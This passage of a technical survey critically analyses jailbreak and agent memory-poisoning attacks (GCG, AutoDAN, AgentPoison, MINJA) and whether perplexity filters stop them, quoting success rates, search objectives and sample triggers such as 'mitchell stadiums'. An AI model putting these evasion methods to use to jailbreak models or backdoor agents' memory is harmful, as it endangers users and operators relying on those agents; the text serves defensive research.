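In 2023, Jain and colleagues ran an early test of a perplexity penalty on chatbots. They used an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it will meet. The attack added a 20-token trigger after a harmful request to jailbreak the chatbot, or make it answer a request it should refuse. They searched for the trigger with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method Zou and colleagues had published earlier that year, which uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tries them out.

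GCG on its own produces gibberish. On five small open models, at most 1% of its triggered prompts passed a filter that measured perplexity over the whole prompt, and none passed a filter that measured it in windows of ten tokens. Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest perplexity among the harmful requests without triggers, so all of those requests passed.

They then gave the search the combined loss

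$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}} .$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the triggered prompts nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, probably because a window that falls inside the trigger contains no ordinary words to dilute it. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the attack ineffective. Even at 0.1, Jain and colleagues judged the attack about as effective as sending the harmful request with no trigger.

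That conclusion seems too negative for shorter triggers. At the same weight, ten-token triggers succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 32% for 20 tokens and 34% for five. They also passed the ten-token windowed filter more often, at 32% compared with 17% for 20 tokens and 27% for five. A longer trigger gives the attacker more possible strings, but with a fixed computing budget the search can try only a limited number, so the extra length may not help. Still, at most 32% of the ten-token triggers can have both passed the filter and worked.

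The filters also flagged ordinary instructions from honest users, with average false-alarm rates of 6.3% for the whole-prompt filter and 8.9% for the windowed one. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to about 16%, depending on which model computed the perplexity. At the refund shop's 10,000 requests a day, 8.9% would be 890 flagged requests. Jain and colleagues called dropping prompts at such rates untenable and suggested passing the flagged ones to other defences.

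They were struck by how badly the search performed, because in image attacks they would expect an optimiser to satisfy both terms of such a loss quickly. They attributed the filter's success to text optimisers being weak and needing a lot of computation (their GCG attack used 513,000 model evaluations), and left open whether better ones would appear.

### The same goal with a different search

The AutoDAN attack, which Zhu and colleagues published later in 2023, had the same two goals and a better search. It starts with an empty trigger and adds tokens from left to right, as a language model does when it writes. At each position it looks for a token $t$ with a high value of

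$$w\,\log p(\tilde y\mid x\oplus\mathbf{t}_{<i}\oplus t)+\log p(t\mid x\oplus\mathbf{t}_{<i}),$$

where $\mathbf{t}_{<i}$ is the trigger so far. The left-hand term rewards tokens that make the target output more likely, and the right-hand term rewards tokens that follow naturally.

Adding the two terms helps the attacker because the attack term then determines the token mainly where several choices would look natural. If two candidate tokens have log-probabilities of −2.0 and −2.3, an advantage of 1 in the attack term for the less likely token reverses their order. If only one continuation is natural, the log-probabilities might instead be −0.05 and −6, and the same advantage would not change the order.

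The stage at which the naturalness term applies also matters. In the penalised version of GCG that Zhu and colleagues tested, the term affected only the final choice from a shortlist drawn up by the gradient alone. Such a shortlist often has no readable token to choose. AutoDAN uses the naturalness term as well as the gradient when it draws up the shortlist. It also doesn't fix the trigger's length. Its success usually peaked within 50 tokens, whereas GCG used 20.

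Zhu and colleagues set a filter to flag 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts, which put the threshold at a perplexity of 884. They scored only the trigger, given the request before it, so the request could not dilute the trigger's score. The table gives the attack's success on harmful requests that were not used in the search.

| Model | No trigger | GCG with penalty, no filter | GCG with penalty, filtered | AutoDAN, with or without filter | Trigger perplexity: GCG with penalty | Trigger perplexity: AutoDAN |
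|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 4.0% | 86.9% | 21.1% | 88.0% | 1,143 | 12 |
| Guanaco 7B | 28.0% | 87.2% | 69.6% | 89.3% | 287 | 42 |
| Pythia 12B | 84.0% | 94.0% | 78.7% | 95.5% | 484 | 63 |

On Vicuna, AutoDAN's triggers had a perplexity of 12, while the median for ordinary prompts was 126. To bring the attack's success below 60%, the filter would have needed a false-alarm rate of over 90%. An operator who did this would block nearly all honest users and still let more than half of the attacks succeed. The two perplexities are not quite alike, because the trigger came after a request that gave the scoring model some context, and context tends to make text more predictable. That is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. (A trigger so much more predictable than ordinary prompts might itself look odd to a filter with a lower limit as well as an upper one.)

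The experiment also helps separate the effect of the new search from other changes since Jain and colleagues' tests, which used a different filter, threshold and version of Vicuna. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the same penalty weight of 0.1 through their own filter, and on Vicuna it succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 88.0% for AutoDAN. So most of the gap must come from the attack. The comparison may be a little unfair to GCG, because they ran it with 20-token triggers, although ten-token ones had done better in the earlier tests.

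The penalty's earlier failure was partly specific to Vicuna, since the penalised GCG attack on Guanaco kept a success rate of 69.6% after filtering. The Pythia results are of little use for judging either method, because that model answered 84% of the harmful requests with no trigger, and an attacker would do better to send the bare request than to use the penalised trigger.

The success rates are somewhat too high because Zhu and colleagues counted as a success any answer that did not open with a stock refusal. In a separate check on Vicuna's responses, that rule gave a success rate of 97.0%, while human labellers found 85.8%.

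Natural triggers can also transfer better to new requests and models, even without a filter. When the search used a single harmful request, AutoDAN's triggers for Vicuna worked on 77.6% of new requests with no filter in place, compared with 44.0% for GCG's. AutoDAN's Vicuna triggers also jailbroke GPT-3.5 66.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for GCG's. Requiring natural text seems to steer the search away from quirks of one request or one model. On Pythia, however, GCG's triggers did slightly better on new requests, at 88.7% compared with 82.0% for AutoDAN's.

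AutoDAN needed higher-perplexity triggers to succeed more often against Llama 2, which has had more safety training. With the weighting that had worked on the other models, it succeeded on 11.3% of new requests, and its triggers had an average perplexity of 225. Giving more weight to the attack raised success to 35.0% and average perplexity to 769. Individual triggers varied widely, so a threshold of 884 would probably have blocked some of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore list AutoDAN as producing readable, low-perplexity text only against weak models.

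### One limit for every attack

Comparing attacks is difficult when each paper measures naturalness with a different model and a different threshold. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, proposed a single hard limit for all attacks. They first released the work in 2024. Their scoring model has no neural network. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens (a bigram) occurs in a corpus of about a trillion tokens and estimates

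$$P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

where $C$ is a count, with one added to the count of every pair so that unseen pairs do not get a probability of zero. An attack must keep the perplexity from this model below 38,276 in every window of eight tokens. At that threshold, 99.9% of windows of natural text pass.

The score doesn't depend on which chatbot is under attack, and computing it takes only a table lookup. Anyone can also see which pair of tokens made a text fail. Longer token sequences separated attacks from natural text less well, because many natural sequences never occur in the corpus.

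The limit is very loose, however. The model uses Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so treating every token as equally likely would give any text a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the limit. Random strings still fail because they contain token pairs that the corpus lacks, and the model gives these pairs extremely low probabilities. A text that passes avoids very rare pairs, but it may still read badly.

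Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks so that each accepted only candidates within the limit. They tested the adapted attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open models.

| Attack | How it finds its text | Average success, no limit | Average success, under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search for a suffix inside a hand-written template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient shortlist, then trial | 28% | 24% |
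| AutoDAN (a different method with the same name, by Liu and colleagues) | Repeated rewriting of existing prompts | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Search among a language model's suggestions | 10% | 10% |

Without adaptation, the filter stopped nearly all the GCG and PRS attacks. After adaptation, these two were still the most successful, ahead of three methods that aim for fluent text from the start. Boreiko and colleagues concluded that the low success rates in Jain and colleagues' adaptive tests had created a false sense of security. Boreiko's results support this for a loose limit on neighbouring tokens. But the fluent methods met a stricter standard than the limit required, and PRS may owe some of its success to its template, which a person wrote in ordinary English.

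Averages also hide differences between models. The limit cut PRS's success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. It had little effect on the newer model because PRS was already using common token pairs there.

A stricter threshold weakened the PRS attack. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered it so that the filter flagged about 5% of natural text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B in a test with 50 requests.

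Boreiko and colleagues also ran PRS against windowed perplexity computed by Llama 2 itself, the kind of filter that had stopped the penalised GCG attack in 2023. With the threshold again set to pass 99.9% of ordinary prompts, the attack succeeded 62% of the time, the same as under the bigram limit and down from 90% with no filter. The median attack took about 1.5 times as much computation under the bigram limit as with no filter, and about seven times as much under Llama 2's perplexity filter. They regard this extra computation as a form of obscurity that can be mistaken for robustness. Jain and colleagues had argued that an attacker's computing budget should count as a real constraint, but a factor of seven would not stop a determined attacker.

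A limit chosen on one kind of text can also fail on another. This one rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the same requests, it rejected 29.0% in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, which would make it unusable for a shop with Finnish customers. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean.

Perplexity filters still do poorly at low false-alarm rates in the most recent of these tests. Zhang and colleagues set a filter's threshold at the 99th percentile of perplexity for real documents, and computed perplexity with a model that was not used to write the attack texts. The filter caught 13.3% of the poisoned RAG documents from their own method and 40.0% of those from BEAST, but none of either method's jailbreak prompts. A check that asked GPT-4o to rate readability caught many more of the BEAST documents, rejecting 81.8% of them.

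### When the text must keep its meaning

Limits on meaning can weaken an attack far more than limits on perplexity. Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with synonyms until a classifier gives the wrong label. Both were presented as preserving the original's meaning and grammar. People rated whether the meaning had survived, on a scale where 4 means "agree", and gave TextFooler's texts an average of 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. One altered review called a film "a grates, lanky flick". Across about 3,100 altered texts, a grammar checker found 294 cases of "a" or "an" before a plural, compared with 20 in the originals. People rarely make that mistake, so it is also a useful clue for a detector.

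Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its conditions. They raised the required similarity between swapped words and between whole sentences until human judges agreed that the meaning was preserved, and they rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. They also removed each condition in turn to measure how much it lowered the attack's success rate. The table gives success rates against the text encoder BERT.

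| Texts | Original conditions | Strict conditions | Strict, without word similarity | Strict, without sentence similarity | Strict, without grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
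| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

Success fell by 71.1 to 87.9 percentage points, a loss of 84% to 94% of the original success rate. Later papers sometimes cite this as a drop of "over 70%", which understates the relative loss.

Nearly all of the drop in attack success came from the requirement to preserve meaning. Removing the grammar check raised success by less than two points, while removing the word-similarity limit recovered more than half of the lost successes on all five datasets. The grammar check might have reduced success more if used alone. A close synonym usually fits the sentence grammatically, so the word-similarity limit probably left few grammatical errors to reject.

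A better search recovered little of the lost success. Under the strict conditions, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's on 10.6%, although GeneticAttack used over 160 times as many model queries. Earlier work had reported TextFooler as the stronger attack, but its apparent lead came from looser conditions. With AutoDAN, by contrast, a new search recovered most of the success lost to a perplexity condition. Synonym swaps leave the attacker few options once each word must keep its meaning, whereas a jailbreak suffix can be almost any fluent text. Morris and colleagues left open whether attacks that paraphrase the whole text would do better under equally strict conditions.

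People also found it harder to recognise altered texts from the stricter attack. Judges who sorted real from altered reviews were right 69.2% of the time with the original attack and 58.8% with the stricter one, compared with 50% for guessing.

These drawbacks apply to attackers who must find a weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a natural trigger and then train the model to respond to it. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a fluent continuation of the text worked almost as well as a rare word. The attack on an agent's memory falls in between. The attacker can write the poisoned entry freely but has not altered the encoder, so they must still search for a phrase that moves the query's embedding to the right place.

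## How does AgentPoison make triggered queries coherent, and how well does it succeed?

AgentPoison searches for the kind of phrase an attacker would need to exploit the refund shop's memory. In *AGENTPOISON*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues also wanted triggered queries to look like normal inputs, a property they call coherence. Their formula expresses coherence as a limit on perplexity. Their search is looser than the formula, and the limit lowered perplexity much more for some agents than for others.

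### The objective and its two constraints

Each poisoned entry is an ordinary query with the trigger $\mathbf{t}$ inserted, stored together with the action the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't have to aim the trigger at any particular entry. If all texts containing the trigger have embeddings close to each other and far from everything else, the nearest neighbours of a triggered query will be the poisoned entries. Queries without the trigger will still fetch genuine cases. Chen and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

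$$\min_{\mathbf{t}}\;L_{\text{uni}}(\mathbf{t})+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(\mathbf{t})\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{tar}}(\mathbf{t})\le\eta_{\text{tar}},\quad L_{\text{coh}}(\mathbf{t})\le\eta_{\text{coh}},$$

and compute each loss over a sample of ordinary queries $q_1,\dots,q_n$.

The uniqueness loss rewards distance from the genuine cases. The attacker groups the embeddings of the stored queries into $N$ clusters with centres $c_1,\dots,c_N$ and takes

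$$L_{\text{uni}}(\mathbf{t})=-\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert E(q_j\oplus\mathbf{t})-c_i\rVert .$$

The minus sign means that the loss falls as the triggered queries move away from the centres. But the loss uses the average distance, so it can be low even when the triggered queries are very close to one genuine cluster. For example, distances of 0.1, 1.4 and 1.5 average 1.0, which gives a lower loss than three distances of 0.9.

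The compactness loss measures how widely the triggered queries scatter around their own average embedding $\bar E(\mathbf{t})$:

$$L_{\text{cpt}}(\mathbf{t})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert E(q_j\oplus\mathbf{t})-\bar E(\mathbf{t})\rVert .$$

Fetching the poisoned entries is of no use to the attacker unless the language model then follows them. The target loss is minus the average probability of the attacker's action $a^*$, given the triggered query and the cases $R_j$ that the agent retrieves for it:

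$$L_{\text{tar}}(\mathbf{t})=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p\big(a^*\mid q_j\oplus\mathbf{t},R_j\big).$$

For a triggered query with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the coherence loss is the average surprise of a small language model, GPT-2 in these experiments:

$$L_{\text{coh}}(\mathbf{t})=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(w_i\mid w_{<i}).$$

This is the logarithm of the query's perplexity. Taking exponentials of both sides of the constraint $L_{\text{coh}}\le\eta_{\text{coh}}$ gives

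$$\text{PPL}(q\oplus\mathbf{t})=e^{L_{\text{coh}}(\mathbf{t})}\le e^{\eta_{\text{coh}}},$$

so a limit of 3.2 nats is a perplexity limit of about 24.5. If the attacker averages the loss over several queries, the limit applies to the geometric mean of their perplexities. Two queries with perplexities of 12 and 48 have a geometric mean of 24 and would satisfy it together, although a filter with the same threshold would block one of them.

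Chen and colleagues score the coherence of the whole query because their trigger can go anywhere in it, including between two sentences. An awkward join between the trigger and the surrounding text therefore counts against the trigger, which it doesn't in LinkPrompt.

### A toy choice among three triggers

Suppose the attacker at the refund shop is choosing among three five-token triggers to add to a 40-token request whose tokens average 3.0 nats each. The attacker sets $\lambda=1$ and $\eta_{\text{coh}}=3.2$, and all three triggers make the refund likely enough to meet the target constraint. The distances are invented.

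| Candidate | Distance from genuine cases | Scatter | $L_{\text{uni}}+L_{\text{cpt}}$ | Average surprise (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gibberish | 1.10 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 3.67 | 39.1 |
| B: an unusual but grammatical phrase | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.70 | 3.11 | 22.4 |
| C: a stock polite phrase | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 18.0 |

Candidate A has the best retrieval score, but its perplexity is above 24.5, so the attacker must reject it and use B. Candidate C reads most naturally but is nearly useless, because honest customers often write such phrases and the encoder places the triggered requests among theirs.

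The result depends on the length of the request. A 400-token email would dilute the gibberish enough for all three candidates to pass, and the attacker would then choose A.

### The search is looser than the formula

AgentPoison's search starts from a phrase that a language model has written to suit the agent's task, so the trigger is initially fairly natural. The search then replaces one token at a time. It uses the gradient of the uniqueness and compactness losses to shortlist replacements, then samples randomly from the shortlist, favouring tokens that keep the query coherent. Among the sampled tokens that meet a loosened version of the target constraint, it keeps the one that most improves retrieval.

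Chen and colleagues use the weighted sampling instead of comparing the coherence loss with the limit $\eta_{\text{coh}}$. They give no value for this limit and explain that it depends heavily on the data.

The weights come from a softmax, which makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The printed formula uses the coherence loss itself as the score, which would favour the least coherent tokens, but the surrounding text describes the opposite, so the sign is presumably a slip. The optimisation formula forbids toy candidate A, but this sampling only makes it somewhat less likely. If the three toy candidates were the shortlist, a single draw would pick A about 20% of the time, B 35% and C 44%. If the search drew two of the three, it would include A almost half the time, and A would then win on retrieval.

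The preference is also weak because the loss is an average over the whole query. In a 400-token query, a replacement that is 6 nats more surprising raises the loss by only 0.015, so by this formula it would be almost as likely to enter the sample as the natural one. Coherence also plays no part in choosing the shortlist, the same fault that Zhu and colleagues found in the penalised version of GCG.

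The target constraint is loose too. Most candidates fail it early in the search, so the search accepts any token that does at least as well as the previous round's trigger. The paper's appendix lists a positive threshold, but the loss as defined lies between −1 and 0, so every trigger would pass if the threshold were taken literally. Chen and colleagues probably meant the threshold as a minimum probability.

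A defender can't assume, then, that AgentPoison's queries stay below some known perplexity. How natural they are is a matter for measurement.

### Three agents and what counted as success

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that writes code to query hospital records. The driving agent's memory came with its published dataset, and the question-answering agent used passages from Wikipedia. The health-record agent normally starts with only four past cases. Nearly every attack worked against a memory that small, so they expanded it to about 700 cases.

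The attacker wanted the driving agent to stop suddenly, another agent to give a wrong or unhelpful answer, and the third to delete patient data. The poisoned entries for the driving agent were real cases in which stopping had been the right decision, with the trigger added, so someone who checked them would find no bad decision. The equivalent at the refund shop would be a set of deserved refunds that all contain the same phrase. For the other two agents, the attacker altered the recorded solution.

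These are the results with GPT-3.5 as the language model and one of the two types of retriever they tried:

| | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 250 | 229 | 100 |
| Entries in memory | about 23,000 | about 10,000 | about 700 |
| Poisoned entries | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Retrieval success | 80.0% | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Target action, once retrieved | 68.5% | 73.6% | 97.9% |
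| End-to-end success | 56.8% | 58.6% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy without trigger, clean memory | 91.6% | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy without trigger, poisoned memory | 91.1% | 65.7% | 72.9% |

The backdoor did almost no harm to queries without the trigger. Retrieval counted as a success only if every case the agent fetched was poisoned, which is a strict standard. The attack also worked with less. A single poisoned entry gave a retrieval rate of 62.0% on average, and a one-token trigger gave 79.0%. (With one poisoned entry, the strict standard can be met only by an agent that fetches one case at a time.)

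The average attack success rate of at least 80% that Chen and colleagues report is the retrieval rate. End-to-end success averaged 62.6% over their 12 combinations of agent, language model and retriever. They also put the share of poisoned entries below 0.1%, which is true of the driving and question-answering agents but not of the health-record agent, where two entries in 700 were poisoned, or nearly 0.3%.

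The end-to-end rates probably include failures that the poisoned memory did not cause. In 18.5% of driving tests, every case retrieved with GCG's triggers was poisoned, and the agent took the target action in 76.1% of those tests. Both steps therefore succeeded in about 14% of tests, but GCG's end-to-end success rate was 37.8%. Some of the gap may come from tests in which only some of the retrieved cases were poisoned. But a driving attack counted as successful if the planned path strayed too far from the correct one over the next three seconds, which can happen without an attack. A question-answering attack counted as successful if the answer was wrong or unhelpful, and the agent answered a third of the questions wrongly even with a clean memory.

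The same problem affected Biblical-style triggers, because clean classifiers often misclassified the triggered texts anyway. Shen and colleagues dealt with it by also testing a clean model on those texts. The equivalent here would be to test an agent with a clean memory on triggered queries, but Chen and colleagues report only accuracy for that agent. The retrieval rates are therefore better evidence of the trigger's effect than the end-to-end rates.

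### What the coherence term changed

Chen and colleagues removed the losses one at a time to measure the effect of each. Each arrow goes from the figure for the attack without the coherence term to the figure for the full attack.

| Agent | Perplexity of triggered queries | Retrieval success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 36.6 → 14.8 | 83.5% → 80.0% | 57.7% → 56.8% |
| Question answering | 81.8 → 76.6 | 67.7% → 65.5% | 52.8% → 58.6% |
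| Health records | 955.4 → 505.0 | 95.4% → 98.9% | 70.5% → 58.3% |

The coherence term cut perplexity by 60% for the driving agent, 47% for the health records agent and only 6% for the question-answering agent. The direction of the effect looks reliable. AgentPoison also tested three versions of the attack that kept the coherence term and dropped one of the other losses, and each had lower perplexity on every agent than the version without the coherence term.

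For driving, adding the coherence term lowered perplexity from 36.6 to 14.8 but reduced retrieval success by 3.5 points and end-to-end success by about one point. That is a small loss if a filter is in place. For question answering, the term did little to improve coherence, and end-to-end success rose by 5.8 points, either by luck or because the search without the term had missed better triggers.

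Chen and colleagues say the coherence term weakens the attack only slightly. On the health-records agent, however, end-to-end success was 12.2 points lower with the term, while retrieval was better. With 100 test cases, the standard error of such a difference is about 7 points if the two samples are independent, so chance could explain much of it. Removing the target loss, which is meant to make the attacker's action more likely, raised end-to-end success on the same agent to 83.6%. These results are a poor basis for estimating how much the coherence term weakens the attack.

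The number of test cases is also unclear. The reported percentages are not whole numbers, so they can't come from a single run of 100 cases. The full attack's end-to-end rate of 58.3% and accuracy of 72.9% fit 56 and 70 cases out of 96. Without the coherence term, the figures are 70.5% and 77.0%, which fit 43 and 47 out of 61. Averaging over repeated runs could also produce these percentages. But if the two versions were tested on different cases, part of the 12-point fall in the end-to-end rate has nothing to do with coherence.

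### How natural the triggers read

One published trigger for the driving agent is "Be safe and make a discipline." It begins like an instruction a passenger might give, but a fluent speaker would not write the last three words. Two worked examples in the paper contain a longer version that ends in "disciplined upbringing quiet", which makes no sense. The driving agent's queries consist mostly of speeds, coordinates and lists of detected objects, so a sentence of advice would stand out to a person whatever its grammar. A perplexity of 14.8 is a poor measure of how noticeable the trigger is, because most of the tokens it averages over belong to the driving data.

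The health-record trigger is "mitchell stadiums". Each word is ordinary, but the pair is out of place in a question about a patient, and nobody would type it by accident. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites this trigger as one that can't be told apart from normal context until it takes effect. That seems doubtful, since a hospital clerk reading the question would probably notice the phrase. The average perplexity of 505 doesn't support the claim either, even though the coherence term nearly halved the perplexity.

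Liu and colleagues' 2023 version of AutoDAN, which rewrites existing prompts, produced a more natural trigger than AgentPoison did: a plain sentence asking the car to keep its passengers safe and stop at once. With this trigger, all the retrieved cases were poisoned in 57.6% of driving tests, compared with 80.0% for AgentPoison, but end-to-end success was 53.6%, only about three points below AgentPoison's. That comparison is not quite fair to AgentPoison, since a car that stops when the query tells it to has arguably made no mistake.

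### Two defences

Chen and colleagues then put two defences in front of the agents: a perplexity filter and a language model that rephrases each query before the agent receives it. Their main text covers driving and question answering, and the health-record results appear only in the appendix.

| | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end success, no defence | 56.8% | 58.6% | 58.3% |
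| End-to-end success, perplexity filter | 47.2% | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| End-to-end success, rephrasing | 50.0% | 62.0% | 17.0% |
| Accuracy without trigger, no defence | 91.1% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy without trigger, perplexity filter | 74.0% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy without trigger, rephrasing | 92.0% | 60.1% | 75.1% |

In the driving task, the filter cut the success rate of GCG's gibberish triggers from 37.8% to 4.6%, but AgentPoison's only from 56.8% to 47.2%. On question answering, GCG's success rate fell from 38.4% to 24.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that perplexity cannot separate their triggered queries from ordinary ones, and their plots show the two distributions largely overlapping.

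AgentPoison reports neither the threshold nor the false-alarm rate, so readers can't calculate how well the attack evades the filter in the usual sense. But in the driving task, accuracy on queries without the trigger fell by 17.1 points when the filter was on. If a blocked query counts as a failed task, the filter must have blocked at least 17% of these queries, well above the false-alarm rates that Jain and colleagues called untenable.

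The filter looks even weaker against AgentPoison once its effect on benign queries is counted. It removed about 17% of the attack's successes and about 19% of the agent's correct answers to benign queries, roughly what blocking driving queries at random would do. This supports the claim that perplexity can't separate triggered driving queries from benign ones, but it doesn't show that the triggered queries read naturally. The same filter only reduced the success rate of BadChain, an earlier attack, from 44.0% to 43.0%, even though BadChain's triggers in this test were strings of florid, obscure words.

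On the other two agents, AgentPoison's success rose slightly with the filter on. A filter that only blocks queries has no obvious way to help the attack, so differences of two or three points in these tests are probably noise. Another possible explanation for question answering is that a blocked query counts as an unhelpful answer, and therefore as a success for the attacker.

Rephrasing worked badly for driving and question answering but cut attack success on health records from 58.3% to 17.0%, with no loss of accuracy. This is the strongest result for any defence in the paper, and it fits poorly with the main text's claim that the trigger is resilient under both defences. The drop is probably because a language model restating a question about a patient will drop or replace the trigger's two unrelated words. When Chen and colleagues rephrased only the trigger and kept its meaning, the attack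 on health records still succeeded 50.0% of the time, so the trigger seems to survive rewording unless the rewriter leaves it out.

The driving trigger suits its context because it is advice to a car, so a rewriter may be more likely to keep it. Low perplexity alone would not give the trigger this advantage.

Small changes to the trigger had mixed effects. Inserting three random letters into the driving trigger cut the retrieval rate from 80.0% to 46.9%, while adding a word hardly mattered. On question answering, every change raised the rate, from 65.5% to between 84.9% and 92.9%. If random changes can improve a trigger that much, the search had not come close to finding the best one.

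### Re-tests with newer models

Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Liu, Liang and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026 with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on question answering and on two collections of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-III. They were comparing their own defence with other methods, including a perplexity filter. The table gives end-to-end success.

| Model | Task | No defence | Perplexity filter |
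|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | eICU records | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | MIMIC-III records | 100% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Question answering | 60.0% | 39.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | eICU records | 62.5% | 44.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MIMIC-III records | 37.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Question answering | 80.0% | 5.0% |

Newer models are not immune once the agent has retrieved the poisoned cases. The attack did at least as well on GPT-5.4-mini as on GPT-3.5.

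The filter results are much harder to interpret. On MIMIC-III with GPT-5.4-mini, the agent still retrieved the poisoned cases every time but never took the target action. The same happened with a trained classifier and with a language model acting as an auditor, so something other than perplexity may have stopped the attack. Liu and colleagues also tested MINJA, which plants its records using only queries. On eICU with Claude Haiku 4.5, the filter appeared to raise MINJA's success from 62.5% to 100%.

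The undefended and filtered agents may have faced different test cases. On eICU, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 70.83% with no defence, which fits 17 cases out of 24, and 66.31% with the filter, which fits 124 out of 187. The tests are therefore weak evidence about whether a filter stops AgentPoison, though they are good evidence that the attack still works on recent models.

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, rebuilt the attack on a memory of 1,000 synthetic records and found that a detail of the test made a large difference. With the trigger in the query, the agent retrieved a poisoned entry every time. With the same queries and no trigger, it did so 25% of the time. Gowda argues that earlier reproductions had measured the attack without the trigger and so understated it fourfold. The 25% is also bad news for the attacker, because a backdoor should stay silent when the trigger is absent. (Gowda counted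 a retrieval if any one of five fetched records was poisoned, an easier standard than that of Chen and colleagues.)

Retrieval did not always lead GPT-4o-mini to take the attacker's action. The model did so in 20% of cases when it could only reply in text and in 48% (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%) when it could use tools. Gowda's search used the encoder's gradients, and its description mentions no coherence term, so these figures are evidence about retrieval and compliance, not about natural wording.

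### Memories that rewrite what they store

AgentPoison assumes that the memory keeps the poisoned entry word for word. Many newer agents instead have a language model pick out the facts worth keeping and restate them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentPoison to inject its entries through conversation and tested it on both kinds of memory. When the memory stored text verbatim, the attack succeeded 43% to 72% of the time, depending on the agent. The success rate was 6% to 31% with A-Mem, which rewrites conversations into linked notes, and at most 2% with LangMem and Mem0, which extract facts and rewrite them.

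Wang and colleagues were proposing a rival attack, so they had no reason to make AgentPoison look good. But Gowda also found that retrieval fell from 100% to 0% after Mem0 rewrote the entries.

The model that extracts facts for memory may drop the trigger as irrelevant, store it apart from the harmful instruction, or reword it so that later queries no longer match. Low perplexity does little to prevent this, because a trigger can be grammatical and still be unrelated to the sentence's topic. The extracting model will tend to treat such a trigger as irrelevant, even though it wasn't installed as a security check. Later attacks on memory must therefore survive the rewriting of stored text as well as any filter, and Wang and colleagues report that an attack designed for this can succeed.

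Researchers now often measure storage as a separate stage. *MemoryDojo* tests five memory systems and reports separate rates for storing the attacker's text, retrieving it, and affecting later tasks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* says that the access AgentPoison-style attacks assume is impractical. But the newer attacks also rely on favourable conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that MINJA's reported rates, over 95% for injection and over 70% for attack success on most datasets, came largely from idealised settings.

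Some later attacks have no trigger phrase to make coherent. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes poisoned memories that take effect when an honest user asks about something close to the attacker's goal, so the triggering query is as natural as any other. When the goal was to change how the assistant behaves, the attack succeeded end to end in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for queries close to the goal and in at most 1.0% for queries on distant topics. When the goal was to make an agent take an action, it succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of cases for close queries and in at most 5.0% for distant ones. In manual tests on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, the attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each.

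## What can perplexity filters catch?

AgentPoison's driving queries mostly got past a perplexity filter that stopped nearly all of GCG's gibberish. Other tests also found that perplexity filters work well against text that nobody would write but poorly against text that a person or a language model might have written. Their performance also depends heavily on how they score the text and which benign texts the operator used to set the threshold.

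### Averaging over the whole input

A whole-input filter blocks any text whose overall perplexity exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas published an early one for jailbreaks in 2023. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that nearly 90% of the GCG strings in that work had a perplexity above 1,000, and that the best threshold was close to that value.

A single threshold suits some lengths of text and not others, because an average over few tokens varies more than an average over many. Suppose the tokens of honest requests average 3.0 nats of surprise with a standard deviation of 3 nats, and treat them as independent. A threshold that passes roughly 98% of honest texts then has to depend on the number of tokens $N$:

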